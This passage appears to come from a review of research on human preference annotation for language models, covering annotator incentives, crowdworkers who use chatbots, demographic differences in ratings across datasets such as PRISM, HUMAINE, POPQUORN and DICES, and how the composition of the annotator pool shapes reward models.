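Their paper also compares two kinds of bonus, assuming that annotators choose how much effort to make. With n checked labels, the developer's loss compared with observing quality directly shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for an all-or-nothing bonus, and to 1/n for pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Quadrupling the number of checks would therefore cut the loss to about a quarter with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with an all-or-nothing bonus. These theoretical results take the developer's measure of quality as given. A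 bonus for matching an expert also gives annotators a reason to guess the expert's choice instead of giving their own.

### Crowdworkers who use language models

A crowdworker may also pass the task to a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used one for open-ended questions. The second figure is self-reported, so the true rate could be higher.

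Both figures are about written answers. Choosing between two responses takes one click, so workers have less reason to use a model, although one who doesn't want to read two long responses could easily paste them into a chatbot. Developers can inspect written text for signs of this, but a choice of A or B looks the same whoever made it. Asking workers to write down their reasons creates some evidence, but they can use a model to write those too.

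The usual quality checks might even favour workers who consult chatbots. Dsouza and Kovatchev estimated the preferences of several small language models from the probability each model assigned to the two responses. Most pairs of models they compared had a weighted kappa above 0.8, about twice the figure for two students, while the models agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. A group of workers who all consulted similar chatbots could therefore look unusually reliable. A developer that screened for agreement might keep these workers and drop people who read the responses and disagreed. The dataset would still list the workers' ages, nationalities and professions, even though a model had made their choices.

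## How judgements differ between demographic groups

Suppose people of all ages prefer model A's travel advice 70% of the time and its programming advice 40% of the time. If 80% of older people's questions are about travel and 80% of younger people's are about programming, older people will choose model A in 64% of comparisons and younger people in 46%. This gap of 18 percentage points comes entirely from the two groups asking about different things, though it could be mistaken for a difference in taste.

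In any study where annotators write their own prompts, differences between groups' ratings may come from the topics they chose. Having everyone judge the same responses to the same prompts rules this out, but a retired teacher may then have to judge answers to questions that only a programmer would ask. Letting annotators write their own prompts is therefore better for measuring how well a model serves each group, while shared prompts and responses are better for testing whether the groups judge differently.

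### What different people ask

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants wrote their own prompts and held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in November and December 2023. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two on any subject, two connected with their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100, and continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers gave no guidelines about what makes a good answer. Ghafouri and colleagues later looked for repeated judgements in this dataset.

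The sample includes groups meant to match the UK and US censuses on age, ethnicity and gender. The full sample is still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all participants speak English.

In the first of three case studies, Kirk and colleagues tested whether different people start different conversations. A program sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics. After controlling for the type of conversation, 11% of the links between identity and topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did. Black participants asked less about climate change than White participants did. Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region did.

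Differences in topic make it harder to compare demographic groups in PRISM, though probably not overwhelmingly so. Among small clusters of very similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People who asked the same question still gave different ratings, but they had often seen answers from different models, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that some participants gave different scores to an answer they had already rated.

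### Which models they prefer

The second case study compared how groups rank the models. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that differences in topic can affect these rankings. For example, if men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 knows little about them, men might rank GPT-4 lower. To reduce this problem, they used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people who had each completed the same number of each of the three conversation types. This balances the types of conversation but not the topics within them.

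The models were ranked by how much time an imaginary walker would spend at each one if it moved from model to model, more often towards whichever wins the comparison. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants from the US, a small Llama model seven places lower among those from Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher among those from Africa.

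Some of this movement is probably chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, first place was spread fairly evenly among the top ten models. Most regions outside the UK and US probably contributed no more than a couple of hundred people, so their rankings would be unstable even if tastes were the same everywhere. Subject matter also changed the ranking. The open model Zephyr did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. A region's ranking could therefore differ simply because its participants chose different controversies.

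### Who picks the model for everyone

In the third case study, which is the closest to a developer's decision, Kirk and colleagues imagined that a small panel picks its favourite of the 21 models and everybody then has to use it. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US representative sample, and panels of 100 made up only of men, only of White people, or only of people aged 45 and over. They measured how well each panel's choice suited the whole population and the people left out, using the chosen model's average rating and the share of participants who had rated it highest in the opening turn. They repeated the exercise for the UK.

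Larger representative panels made better choices. A panel of 100 was at least as likely as a smaller one to reach any given level of satisfaction. By the same standard, an all-male panel served the US population worse than a mixed one.

The all-White panels appeared to choose better for the US population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but worse for people who were not White. This may be because White people are the majority, so 100 of them give a steadier estimate of the majority's favourite than a representative panel of 100 does. A developer who looked only at the population average would conclude that excluding minorities had improved the panel's choices.

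These comparisons show which panel did better but not whether the difference would matter to a user, because one panel can be consistently better by a very small amount. The choice was also between 21 finished models, whereas preference labels are used to change how a single model behaves.

No panel could have chosen a model that pleased everyone. Even the most popular model in the US was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared, usually beside three others. Random choice among four models would give 25%. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone in a population. Real differences in taste probably explain much of the disagreement, but people choosing between four similar short answers would also sometimes pick another model by accident.

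### Age in a larger study

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used a similar design with many more people. Their project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 participants in the US and UK to compare 28 models, most of them now superseded. Participants chose a topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on each of four qualities.

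The researchers measured how far each model's rank in a demographic group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, placed higher among older people. The overall rate of ties also rose with age, from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest.

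All three authors work for Prolific, the platform that recruited the participants. Prolific sells demographically representative samples, so it benefits if developers conclude that they need such samples. The company has released the data, so others can check the analysis.

Ranks can make small differences look large. HUMAINE gives each model a score out of 27, which is the number of points it would be expected to earn if it were compared once with each of the other 27 models, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Suppose five models score 13.9, 13.8, 13.7, 13.6 and 13.5. If one age group likes the last model slightly more and its score rises by half a point, it moves from fifth to first among them. That half point is equivalent to fewer than two extra wins in a hundred comparisons.

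The statistical model behind these scores extends Bradley–Terry to allow ties. If η is model A's advantage over model B for a particular rater, then

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν) and P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

where ν controls how common ties are. The advantage is the difference between the two models' general skill, plus an adjustment for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. If evenly matched models tie about 10% of the time, an adjustment of only 0.04 in η against each of a model's rivals would produce the half-point gain in the example.

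Petrova and colleagues report group differences as ranks and tie rates, but do not give the size of these adjustments or each group's scores. Magistral's fall from second to tenth could therefore reflect a large loss of support or a small one among closely matched models. They report that the credible intervals of the models just below the top two overlap closely, and that many lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable.

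The comparison between attributes is more reliable than the size of any one effect. Ranks exaggerate differences by ethnicity and politics as well as by age, but the shift for age is about twice as large. The researchers recruited similar numbers of people for each of their 22 groups, so small samples are unlikely to explain the larger shift for age.

However, differences in topic might explain the 2.8-place shift between age groups. Both models received the same messages, which makes each participant's comparison fair, but a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old probably asked about different things. The researchers had a language model classify every conversation by subject, and the most common were health, sport, technology and cooking. The ranking model didn't use these classifications. Comparing age groups within each subject would show how much of the shift comes from taste.

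Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. Most conversations about recipes or football give a model no chance to behave unsafely, so groups with different views of safety would have had little to disagree about. Studies of safety therefore need prompts that raise safety issues.

### The same comments and emails

Earlier studies gave everyone the same texts. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, a dataset of ratings from Americans who matched the national population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were on a scale from 1 to 5. In another, 506 people rated how polite work emails were on the same scale. People wrote all of these texts, so the study shows how groups judge language in general, not how they judge model responses.

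The table shows how much each group's average rating differed from a reference group's, after adjusting for the text and the other attributes analysed. Asterisks mark differences that were statistically significant in the paper (p < 0.05).

| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | −0.02 | −0.04* |
| Non-binary people, compared with men | −0.24* | −0.05 |
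| Black, compared with Asian | +0.18* | +0.19* |
| Hispanic or Latino, compared with Asian | −0.41* | +0.06 |
| White, compared with Asian | −0.10* | +0.06* |
| Aged 60–64, compared with 18–25 | +0.31* | +0.25* |
| Over 65, compared with 18–25 | +0.12* | +0.21* |
| College degree, compared with high school | −0.02 | −0.15* |
| Graduate degree, compared with high school | +0.05 | −0.14* |

Most of the differences are small. Black annotators rated comments about 0.29 points more offensive on average than White annotators did. The difference between men and women was close to zero on both tasks.

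The significance tests are probably too lenient. Pei and Jurgens allowed for differences between texts but not between annotators, so their analysis treats 50 ratings from one person as 50 independent observations. If a personal tendency to score high or low accounted for 10% of the remaining variation, the true margins of error would be about 2.4 times as large. The difference between Black and Asian annotators on offensiveness would then no longer be significant, but the differences for Hispanic annotators and people aged 60 to 64 would remain significant.

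Some of the effects may also come from how people use a rating scale. Black annotators and people over 60 rated comments as more offensive, but they also rated emails as more polite. People who are easily offended would probably rate emails as less polite, whereas a tendency to pick higher numbers would raise both ratings. This explanation is only a possibility, because different norms could produce the same pattern and different people did the two tasks. A tendency to pick higher numbers would not affect pairwise choices.

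Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average ratings with the original scores for the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for White annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, and they suggest that the original annotators were probably White. A simpler explanation is that the Black and Asian averages were based on fewer ratings. Each comment received about nine ratings, and in a sample that matches the US population perhaps six would come from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. If the reliability of one rating is 0.29, the study's overall agreement, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that averaging one rating instead of six would reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42. The different correlations are therefore not good evidence that the groups disagree about which comments are offensive.

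### Chatbot safety

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), from Google and academic researchers, applies the same-item design to conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. In the part of the dataset best suited to comparing groups, 123 Americans rated all 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. The researchers recruited for a balance of age, gender and ethnicity, and later dropped 19 raters for poor work.

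Demographic groups can differ greatly in how they judge a single conversation. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe one in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% judged it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The gaps were smaller between the oldest and youngest raters (67% and 55%) and between women and men (61% and 55%).

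The 34-point gap is not typical, because the researchers chose this conversation to illustrate their point. In the same analysis, *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) found that safety ratings did not differ substantially by ethnicity or gender alone, but did differ between combinations of the two. American history can obviously affect how someone judges a reference to lynching. Averaging over 350 conversations about many subjects hides a disagreement that is concentrated in a few of them.

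Homan and colleagues analysed 252 raters in the US and India and found that the combined effects of ethnicity and gender were particularly strong for South Asian and East Asian women. They also found that Indigenous and South Asian raters responded more strongly to how harmful a conversation was. These findings need replication because only ten raters were Indigenous, and many of the South Asian raters were probably in India, which makes ethnicity and country hard to separate.

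The data cleaning could also have hidden some group differences, because one reason for reviewing a rater was that the rater disagreed unusually often with the others. But the researchers inspected each case before excluding anyone.

Prabhakaran and colleagues propose a measure for finding groups with a distinct outlook:

Group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

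If agreement is 0.30 among members of a group and 0.24 between members and outsiders, the index is 1.25. A value near 1 means membership makes little difference, even if everybody disagrees a great deal. To test significance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and count how often a random group gets a value as extreme as the real one. The shuffle keeps each rater's labels together, so the test avoids the error in POPQUORN's analysis.

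Using the index to decide which attribute needs a diverse sample can be misleading, because Prabhakaran and colleagues score each attribute by the highest value among its groups. An attribute with five groups has more chances of a high value than one with two, so ethnicity would tend to look more important than gender even if neither mattered.

Google's trust and safety experts also labelled the conversations in DICES. Their labels differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations, nearly always because the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe". Part of the difference comes from the majority rule, which counts a conversation as safe even if 45% of raters call it unsafe. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so their labels reflect company policy as well as skill. Replacing a diverse crowd with these experts would change more labels than most adjustments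 to the crowd's demographics.

### When the responses are nearly alike

POPQUORN and DICES show how groups score one text at a time, but a preference label records which of two or more responses a person favours. Groups can reveal different preferences only if the responses differ in ways that matter to them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the responses in most preference datasets don't differ in these ways.

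A small addition to the Bradley–Terry formula shows why. Suppose each response has a quality q that everyone values equally, and also expresses some value, such as religious faith, to a degree v. Group g likes that value by an amount w_g. The chance that a member of the group prefers A to B is

σ(q_A − q_B + w_g(v_A − v_B))

Two replies to someone struggling with a loss might be equally good, but one draws on faith (v = 1) and the other doesn't (v = 0). If w_g is 1 for religious people and −1 for secular people, 73% of the religious group and 27% of the secular group will choose the religious reply, a gap of 46 percentage points. If the replies differ by only 0.1 in v, the gap shrinks to 5 points. If both replies are secular, v_A equals v_B, so w_g has no effect and the groups give the same labels. A developer who collected labels only on such pairs could wrongly conclude that religion makes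 no difference, even with a balanced annotator pool.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose between four responses to each. The researchers prepared one balanced response and two that expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, or personal freedom versus material security. The fourth was an ordinary reply from a Llama model.

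Preferences varied widely within every country, and the average person was close to the balanced position. Twenty-one models then answered the same prompts. Nearly all their English answers leaned towards secular reasoning and personal freedom, which matched the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed.

Some of the variation between people is probably chance. Each person's position on a dimension is an average over roughly seven prompts, so someone who chose at random between the three prepared responses would often end up far from the centre. Comparing each person's choices on two halves of the prompts would show how stable their position was. The survey also used responses that differed unusually clearly, so it shows how much people can disagree about values but doesn't measure how often they disagree about the responses they normally see.

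To get more varied responses, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes similar ones less likely. Four ordinary answers included at least one with traditional values 15% of the time, compared with 60% for the new method. For answers that emphasised security, the figure rose from 30% to 53%.

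A training experiment supports their explanation. A language model labelled PRISM's original responses according to a specified value, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on the labels. The tuned models barely moved towards that value. Models tuned on the more varied responses beat the untuned models in about 70–90% of comparisons. The labelling model applied one value throughout, so human inconsistency can't have caused the failure with the original responses.

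The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The annotators judged responses to both set prompts and their own prompts, so the dataset combines the two designs. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, whereas PRISM and Anthropic's early preference data had only one annotator per prompt. Because several people from each group judged the same prompt, researchers can test whether groups prefer different responses.

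The responses compared in PRISM and HUMAINE may also have been too similar to reveal differences between groups. Small group differences in these datasets are therefore weak evidence that the groups share the same values, though they may accurately reflect how much the groups disagree about current models' responses.

### Which attributes show effects

Age has the most consistent effects. Age produced the largest shifts in HUMAINE, and people over 60 gave higher ratings than the youngest adults on both POPQUORN tasks. It is less clear how much of these differences comes from different topics or different use of the rating scale. Even a reliable gap between age groups may not help much in predicting one person's label.

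Ethnicity also affects ratings in several studies, but the effect depends heavily on the content. The gap between Black and White raters was very large for the conversation about lynching, modest for ordinary offensive comments, and hard to detect in DICES as a whole. Researchers testing for an effect of ethnicity should examine the topics where they expect one before averaging across all topics.

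Country and region affected model rankings in PRISM, but the samples were small and the prompts differed. Zhang and colleagues' survey found wide disagreement within each country, so researchers can get varied views without recruiting from more countries. Ali and colleagues' US–German study is also relevant to national differences, but it belongs with the work on trained models.

There is less evidence on politics and education. HUMAINE found a modest effect of political affiliation, about as large as that of ethnicity. In POPQUORN, people with degrees rated emails as less polite, but education made no significant difference to ratings of offensiveness.

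Differences between men and women are the least consistent across studies. They were tiny in POPQUORN, and gender alone made no substantial difference in DICES. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite an earlier study of sentiment labels that found differences by race but not by gender. In PRISM, women and men raised different topics, and all-male panels chose models that suited the US population less well. The panel result may have arisen because men and women prefer different answers or because they asked the models different questions.

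## How well demographics predict one person's judgement

Two groups' average ratings can differ reliably even when group membership is a very weak predictor of any one person's rating. Suppose two groups of 400 people rate the same response, and their averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the usual spread of ratings within a group). The difference would be more than four times its standard error, so a researcher could be confident that it was real.

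If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group with the higher average gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. Each group's average lies 0.15 standard deviations from the overall average, so group membership explains only about 2% of the variance in ratings (0.15² = 0.0225). Predicting each person's rating from their group's average instead of the overall average would reduce the typical error by about 1%.

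Gaps of this size occur in real data. In POPQUORN, offensiveness ratings differ by 0.31 points between the youngest adults and people aged 60 to 64. This is about a third of a standard deviation, because ratings of a single comment in that dataset have an average standard deviation of about 0.91 points (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*).

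The ecological fallacy is inferring something about a person from their group's average. A developer commits it by treating one 62-year-old's lenient rating as a mistake because older people are stricter on average, or by hiring one 62-year-old to represent all older people.

Black and White raters differed widely over the DICES conversation about "the lynching tree" (70% against 36%), but guessing each rater's answer from race would still often be wrong. With equal numbers of Black and White raters, the guesses would be right about 67% of the time, and race would explain about 12% of the variance in answers.

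### Demographics or a name tag

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can learn to predict individual annotators' ratings from their demographics. They combined five datasets covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,648 ratings from 2,614 annotators in the US. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B, built the same way as many reward models, to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text. One version received only the text. The others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

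When the model was tested on new texts but with annotators whose ratings it had seen in training, demographics improved its predictions slightly and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no substantial difference. An ID number lets the model link a person's ratings in training and learn their habits, even though it contains no information about their background.

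For annotators who were not in the training data, adding demographics or ID numbers improved the model's predictions negligibly, if at all. A new annotator's ID number could not have helped, because the model had no earlier ratings linked to it. But anything the model had learned about how women or older people tend to rate should have applied to new annotators in those groups.

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that demographics had helped predict familiar annotators' judgements by identifying the individual annotators. If a dataset has only one Asian woman aged 60 to 64 with a graduate degree, her profile identifies her just as an ID number would. They compared annotators with unique profiles to annotators with common ones. Demographics improved predictions a good deal for those with unique profiles, but not consistently for those with common ones.

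Group differences could still exist despite these results, because the researchers scored the model on whether it predicted the exact rating on a three- or five-point scale. If older people rate a comment 0.3 points higher on average, the most likely rating is often the same for old and young, so a model that had learned the difference would score little better. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the results may be due to small demographic effects rather than because language models can't learn them. They cite earlier work in which annotator characteristics alone explained less than 10% of the variance in every dataset examined.

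An earlier paper by Orlikowski and other colleagues, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), also found that demographics added nothing once a model had annotators' identities. Unlike that paper, the 2025 experiments tested combinations of attributes, such as age together with education, so a lack of detail in the profiles probably doesn't explain the result.

Orlikowski and colleagues report that Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found the opposite pattern, in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings and ID numbers made them worse than using the text alone. An ID number is useful only if the model has enough of that person's ratings to learn from. This may partly explain why the findings differ, but nobody has established the reason.

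### Tone and everyday advice

Two studies of language-model use found little difference between demographic groups, although neither set out mainly to look for one.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured how human-like a response sounds. They compared the probability that GPT-2, an older language model, assigns to the text after "He said" or "She said" with the probability it assigns to the same text after "It said". "Happy to help!" scores high and a block of code scores low. In PRISM, where participants rated answers to their own prompts, the preferred responses were about 4% less human-like than the others. The researchers found no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models, though they had wondered whether some groups, such as women, might prefer a warmer style.

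The overall preference was only 4%, so any differences between groups were likely to be small and hard to detect, and a non-significant result doesn't show that they are zero. The subject of the conversation did matter, and for greetings people preferred the more human-like response. People also differ in how much warmth they want, even if their age and gender don't predict it. In a separate comparison, some annotators praised a response as "friendly" and "personable", while others found such responses "too friendly".

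For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues asked people which of two actions was better in 2,262 everyday dilemmas. In one, a manager frightened of layoffs asks whether to admit this to an equally frightened team or hide it. In each dilemma, one action expresses a particular trait and the other goes against it. Ten people judged each dilemma, drawn from a pool of 550 who lived mainly in the US and UK. The table shows how often members of some of the larger groups chose the action that expressed the trait.

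| Trait | Women | Men | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55+ | England | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Emotion regulation | 47% | 48% | 48% | 51% | 50% | 46% |
| Empathy | 41% | 43% | 47% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 42% | 42% | 43% | 41% | 43% | 41% |

Taubenfeld and colleagues describe these rates as consistent across groups but give no significance test alongside them. The youngest adults' higher rate for empathy might be a real difference. But the differences in the table are all far too small to tell one group from another, even though people disagreed sharply about many of the dilemmas. Most of that disagreement must therefore lie within the groups or depend on the particular dilemma.

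Group differences that run in opposite directions on different dilemmas could also cancel out in the averages. Ten judgements per dilemma are too few to check for this in each dilemma separately, but the researchers could compare groups of similar dilemmas.

### A model built around groups

Xu and colleagues argue that earlier models failed to find demographic patterns because of their design. Their model contains several small sub-networks called experts (unrelated to professional expertise). For each rating, it combines the text with learned descriptions of the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups, then sends the result to the two or three experts that suit it best. Some experts are meant to specialise in how particular groups judge.

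They compared the model with several others on five datasets, measuring how far each prediction fell from the person's actual rating. It did best where annotators disagreed a lot and demographics were related to their ratings. On toxicity ratings from 17,172 people, it beat every other model for every demographic group. On the DICES safety conversations, where demographics were only weakly related to ratings, a fine-tuned Llama model did better.

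This contradicts *Beyond Demographics* less than it seems. The new model receives each annotator's identity as well as their demographics, and in four of the five datasets between 85% and 92% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data, so it could have done well by learning individuals' habits. The toxicity result is the most interesting because only 40% of annotators overlapped, but even there the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from demographics. Removing the demographic descriptions and testing only on new annotators would measure this more directly.

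In one dataset, in which people rated how doctors spoke to patients, the background information also included how much each annotator trusted doctors and the medical system. Such trust is an attitude rather than a demographic trait, and it influences these ratings much more directly than age or race do.

### Asking a model to answer as a group member

Some developers skip the training and use demographic prompting, which means telling a language model to judge a text as, for example, a Black woman with a college degree would. They do this because it might replicate a diverse annotator pool without the cost of recruiting one.

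Xu and colleagues gave four models personas and tested how closely their ratings matched people's real ones. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, was on average closer to the real ratings than a constant guess of the dataset's mean on three of the five datasets. On the other two, its average error was larger than that of the constant guess, at 0.93 points against 0.85 for politeness and 1.02 against 0.87 for doctors' communication. The researchers call the match with human ratings moderate. They compared the models with random guesses and with the mean, but not with the same models without a persona, so the successes may come more from reading the text well than from the persona.

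The researchers then added the artificial ratings to their training data. This helped for offensiveness and safety, but not for doctors' communication. Where it helped, personas drawn at random worked better than personas chosen to represent a range of demographic profiles and rating habits. That is hard to explain if the improvement came from accurate group perspectives.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked which groups demographic prompting works for. They had 23 open-weight models rate intimacy, offensiveness and politeness, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the five rating options with the ratings from real members of the group. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and falls further when the model puts probability on options far from people's ratings.

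One comment in their data complained about men making laws over women's bodies. Four men all chose the second or third option on the offensiveness scale, while two of four women found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. The averages are identical, although the women disagreed much more. Told to answer as a man, Llama 70B matched the men well, with a score of 0.91, up from about 0.76 without a profile. Told to answer as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and scored 0.67, barely above the 0.64 it had without a profile. The model reduced a divided group to one opinion. (Eight people can't show what men and women think of the comment, but they do show what an average hides.)

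Without a demographic profile in the prompt, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Adding a profile moved them closer to majority groups and further from minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, where profiles that combined two attributes made the harm worse. Only instruction-tuned models showed this imbalance, so Occhipinti and colleagues identify instruction tuning as a possible cause. A developer who used profiles to make up for missing minority annotators could get labels further from those annotators' views than with no profile.

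In this comparison, each text had only about six human ratings, so a smaller group's "distribution" for one text was often a single person's answer. The researchers checked their group comparisons by equalising the number of ratings and by testing whether the model's top choice matched the group's most common one. These checks make an artefact less likely, but the results are averages over many texts, so they don't show whether a model can represent a group on any one text.

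### Values, experience and past ratings

If demographics predict a person's judgement poorly because they are only distantly related to it, the person's values or relevant experience might predict it better. To test this, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, collected unusually detailed information about their raters. They generated 62,612 prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful and selected 150, favouring borderline cases. One hundred Americans each rated all 150 from 0 to 100 for the harm that a helpful and accurate answer would do.

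The participants reported ten demographic and background characteristics. They also completed questionnaires on values, moral concerns, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. The researchers condensed the answers into three factors. The first contrasts respect for power and authority with concern for everyone's welfare, the second combines empathy with open-mindedness, and the third contrasts tradition with a liking for pleasure and novelty.

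People who had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more often gave higher harm ratings on average. Participants who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation had no significant effect by themselves. Some traits also mattered in combination. For instance, ratings differed more by political views among people who had experienced more online toxicity.

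The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each set of information explained.

| Information used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Annotator traits (demographic and psychological) | 2.3% |
| Annotator traits and their combinations | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Features of the prompt and annotator traits | 30.7% |

The 2.3% covers values and demographics together, so this study gives no sign that a values questionnaire predicts harm ratings well. The figure may even overstate the contribution of traits. With only 100 people, ten traits unrelated to harm ratings would still explain about 10% of the differences between people's average ratings by chance. If those differences made up a fifth of all the variation, the unrelated traits would explain about 2% of the total. Li and colleagues' test of traits accounted for differences between prompts but not between annotators,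 so, like the POPQUORN analysis, it probably makes small effects look more certain than they are.

Li and colleagues point out that traits could not have explained much of the variation in ratings, because most of it comes from the prompts. A trait that makes someone stricter about everything can explain only differences in overall severity. For preference labels, it matters more whether people with different traits respond differently to particular content. The researchers found 21 such interactions. For example, references to harming children raised the ratings of White, straight and liberal participants more than those of others. But the effects were tiny, with the largest adding less than 0.04 standard deviations to a rating when the trait and the prompt feature were each one standard deviation above average.

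Attitudes may predict a person's judgement better when they concern the subject of the task. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a small study by Jiang and colleagues (2024) in which such attitudes mattered more than demographics. The PluriHarms questionnaires measured general outlook. The answer to a question such as "Should a chatbot discuss methods of self-harm with a researcher?" would probably better predict how someone rates prompts on self-harm.

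The best predictor in PluriHarms was the person's own earlier ratings. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a participant's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when it received the average ratings of all participants. When the person's ratings were first summarised as a written list of values, the error was 23 points, so the summary lost much of the useful information.

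Part of this improvement comes from learning how harshly or leniently each person rates in general. An error of 20 points is still large, but some of that error is unavoidable because people in this dataset sometimes gave very different ratings to two versions of the same request.

### Why the pool still matters

Despite these results, the demographics of the annotator pool still matter, because training depends on the pool's overall choices, not on whether anyone can predict a single annotator's.

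The two groups whose averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations might differ in how much they like response A compared with response B. If one group leans slightly towards A and the other leans towards B by the same amount, 56% of the first group and 44% of the second will choose A. Knowing a person's group would therefore predict their choice correctly only 56% of the time. A large group's majority vote is easier to predict, because individual differences mostly cancel out while the shared leaning remains. If 101 members of each group vote, A wins about 89% of the time in the first group and about 11% of the time in the second.

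Changing the pool from equal numbers to a 70:30 split in favour of the first group would raise A's share of the votes only from 50% to about 52%. The pool's composition matters far more for content on which groups differ sharply. In a pool with equal numbers of Black and White raters, 53% would call the conversation about lynching unsafe. If only one rater in ten were Black, 39% would call it unsafe and the majority label would change to "safe".

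Because demographics predict individuals badly, a demographically balanced pool of annotators can still have unbalanced values. Suppose half the public would prefer a warm reply to the grieving user and half a prudent one, and that this split is the same for men and women of every age. A developer recruits a pool that matches the census on age and sex, but uses a platform whose members are more likely than the public to want comfort. If 70% of the recruits in every age group and of each sex prefer the warm reply, the labels will favour warmth by 70 to 30 even though the pool looks representative. Reweighting the labels by age or sex would not change this. The developer would discover the problem only by asking the recruits and a sample of the public the same questions about what they want from a reply.

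## How the annotator pool changes the trained model

Suppose one group of annotators prefers response A to response B 70% of the time, and another prefers it 30% of the time. If the first group makes up 60% of the pool, A wins 54% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), and a reward model fitted to them scores A about 0.16 points above B. With the first group alone, the gap would be 0.85. If the first group makes up 40%, A wins 46% of comparisons and the reward model scores B about 0.16 points above A, so training pushes the language model towards B.

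A weak drift penalty can magnify a gap as small as 0.16, because the tuned model's odds depend on the gap divided by β, the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either response, the tuned model produces A rather than B 83% of the time with the first pool and 17% of the time with the second. At β = 1, it would match the annotators' split. When opinion is almost evenly divided, a modest change in who does the labelling can therefore change which response the model usually gives.

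### What one reward model learns from several groups

With only two responses, the fitted scores follow the majority. With more responses, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on hidden groups ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

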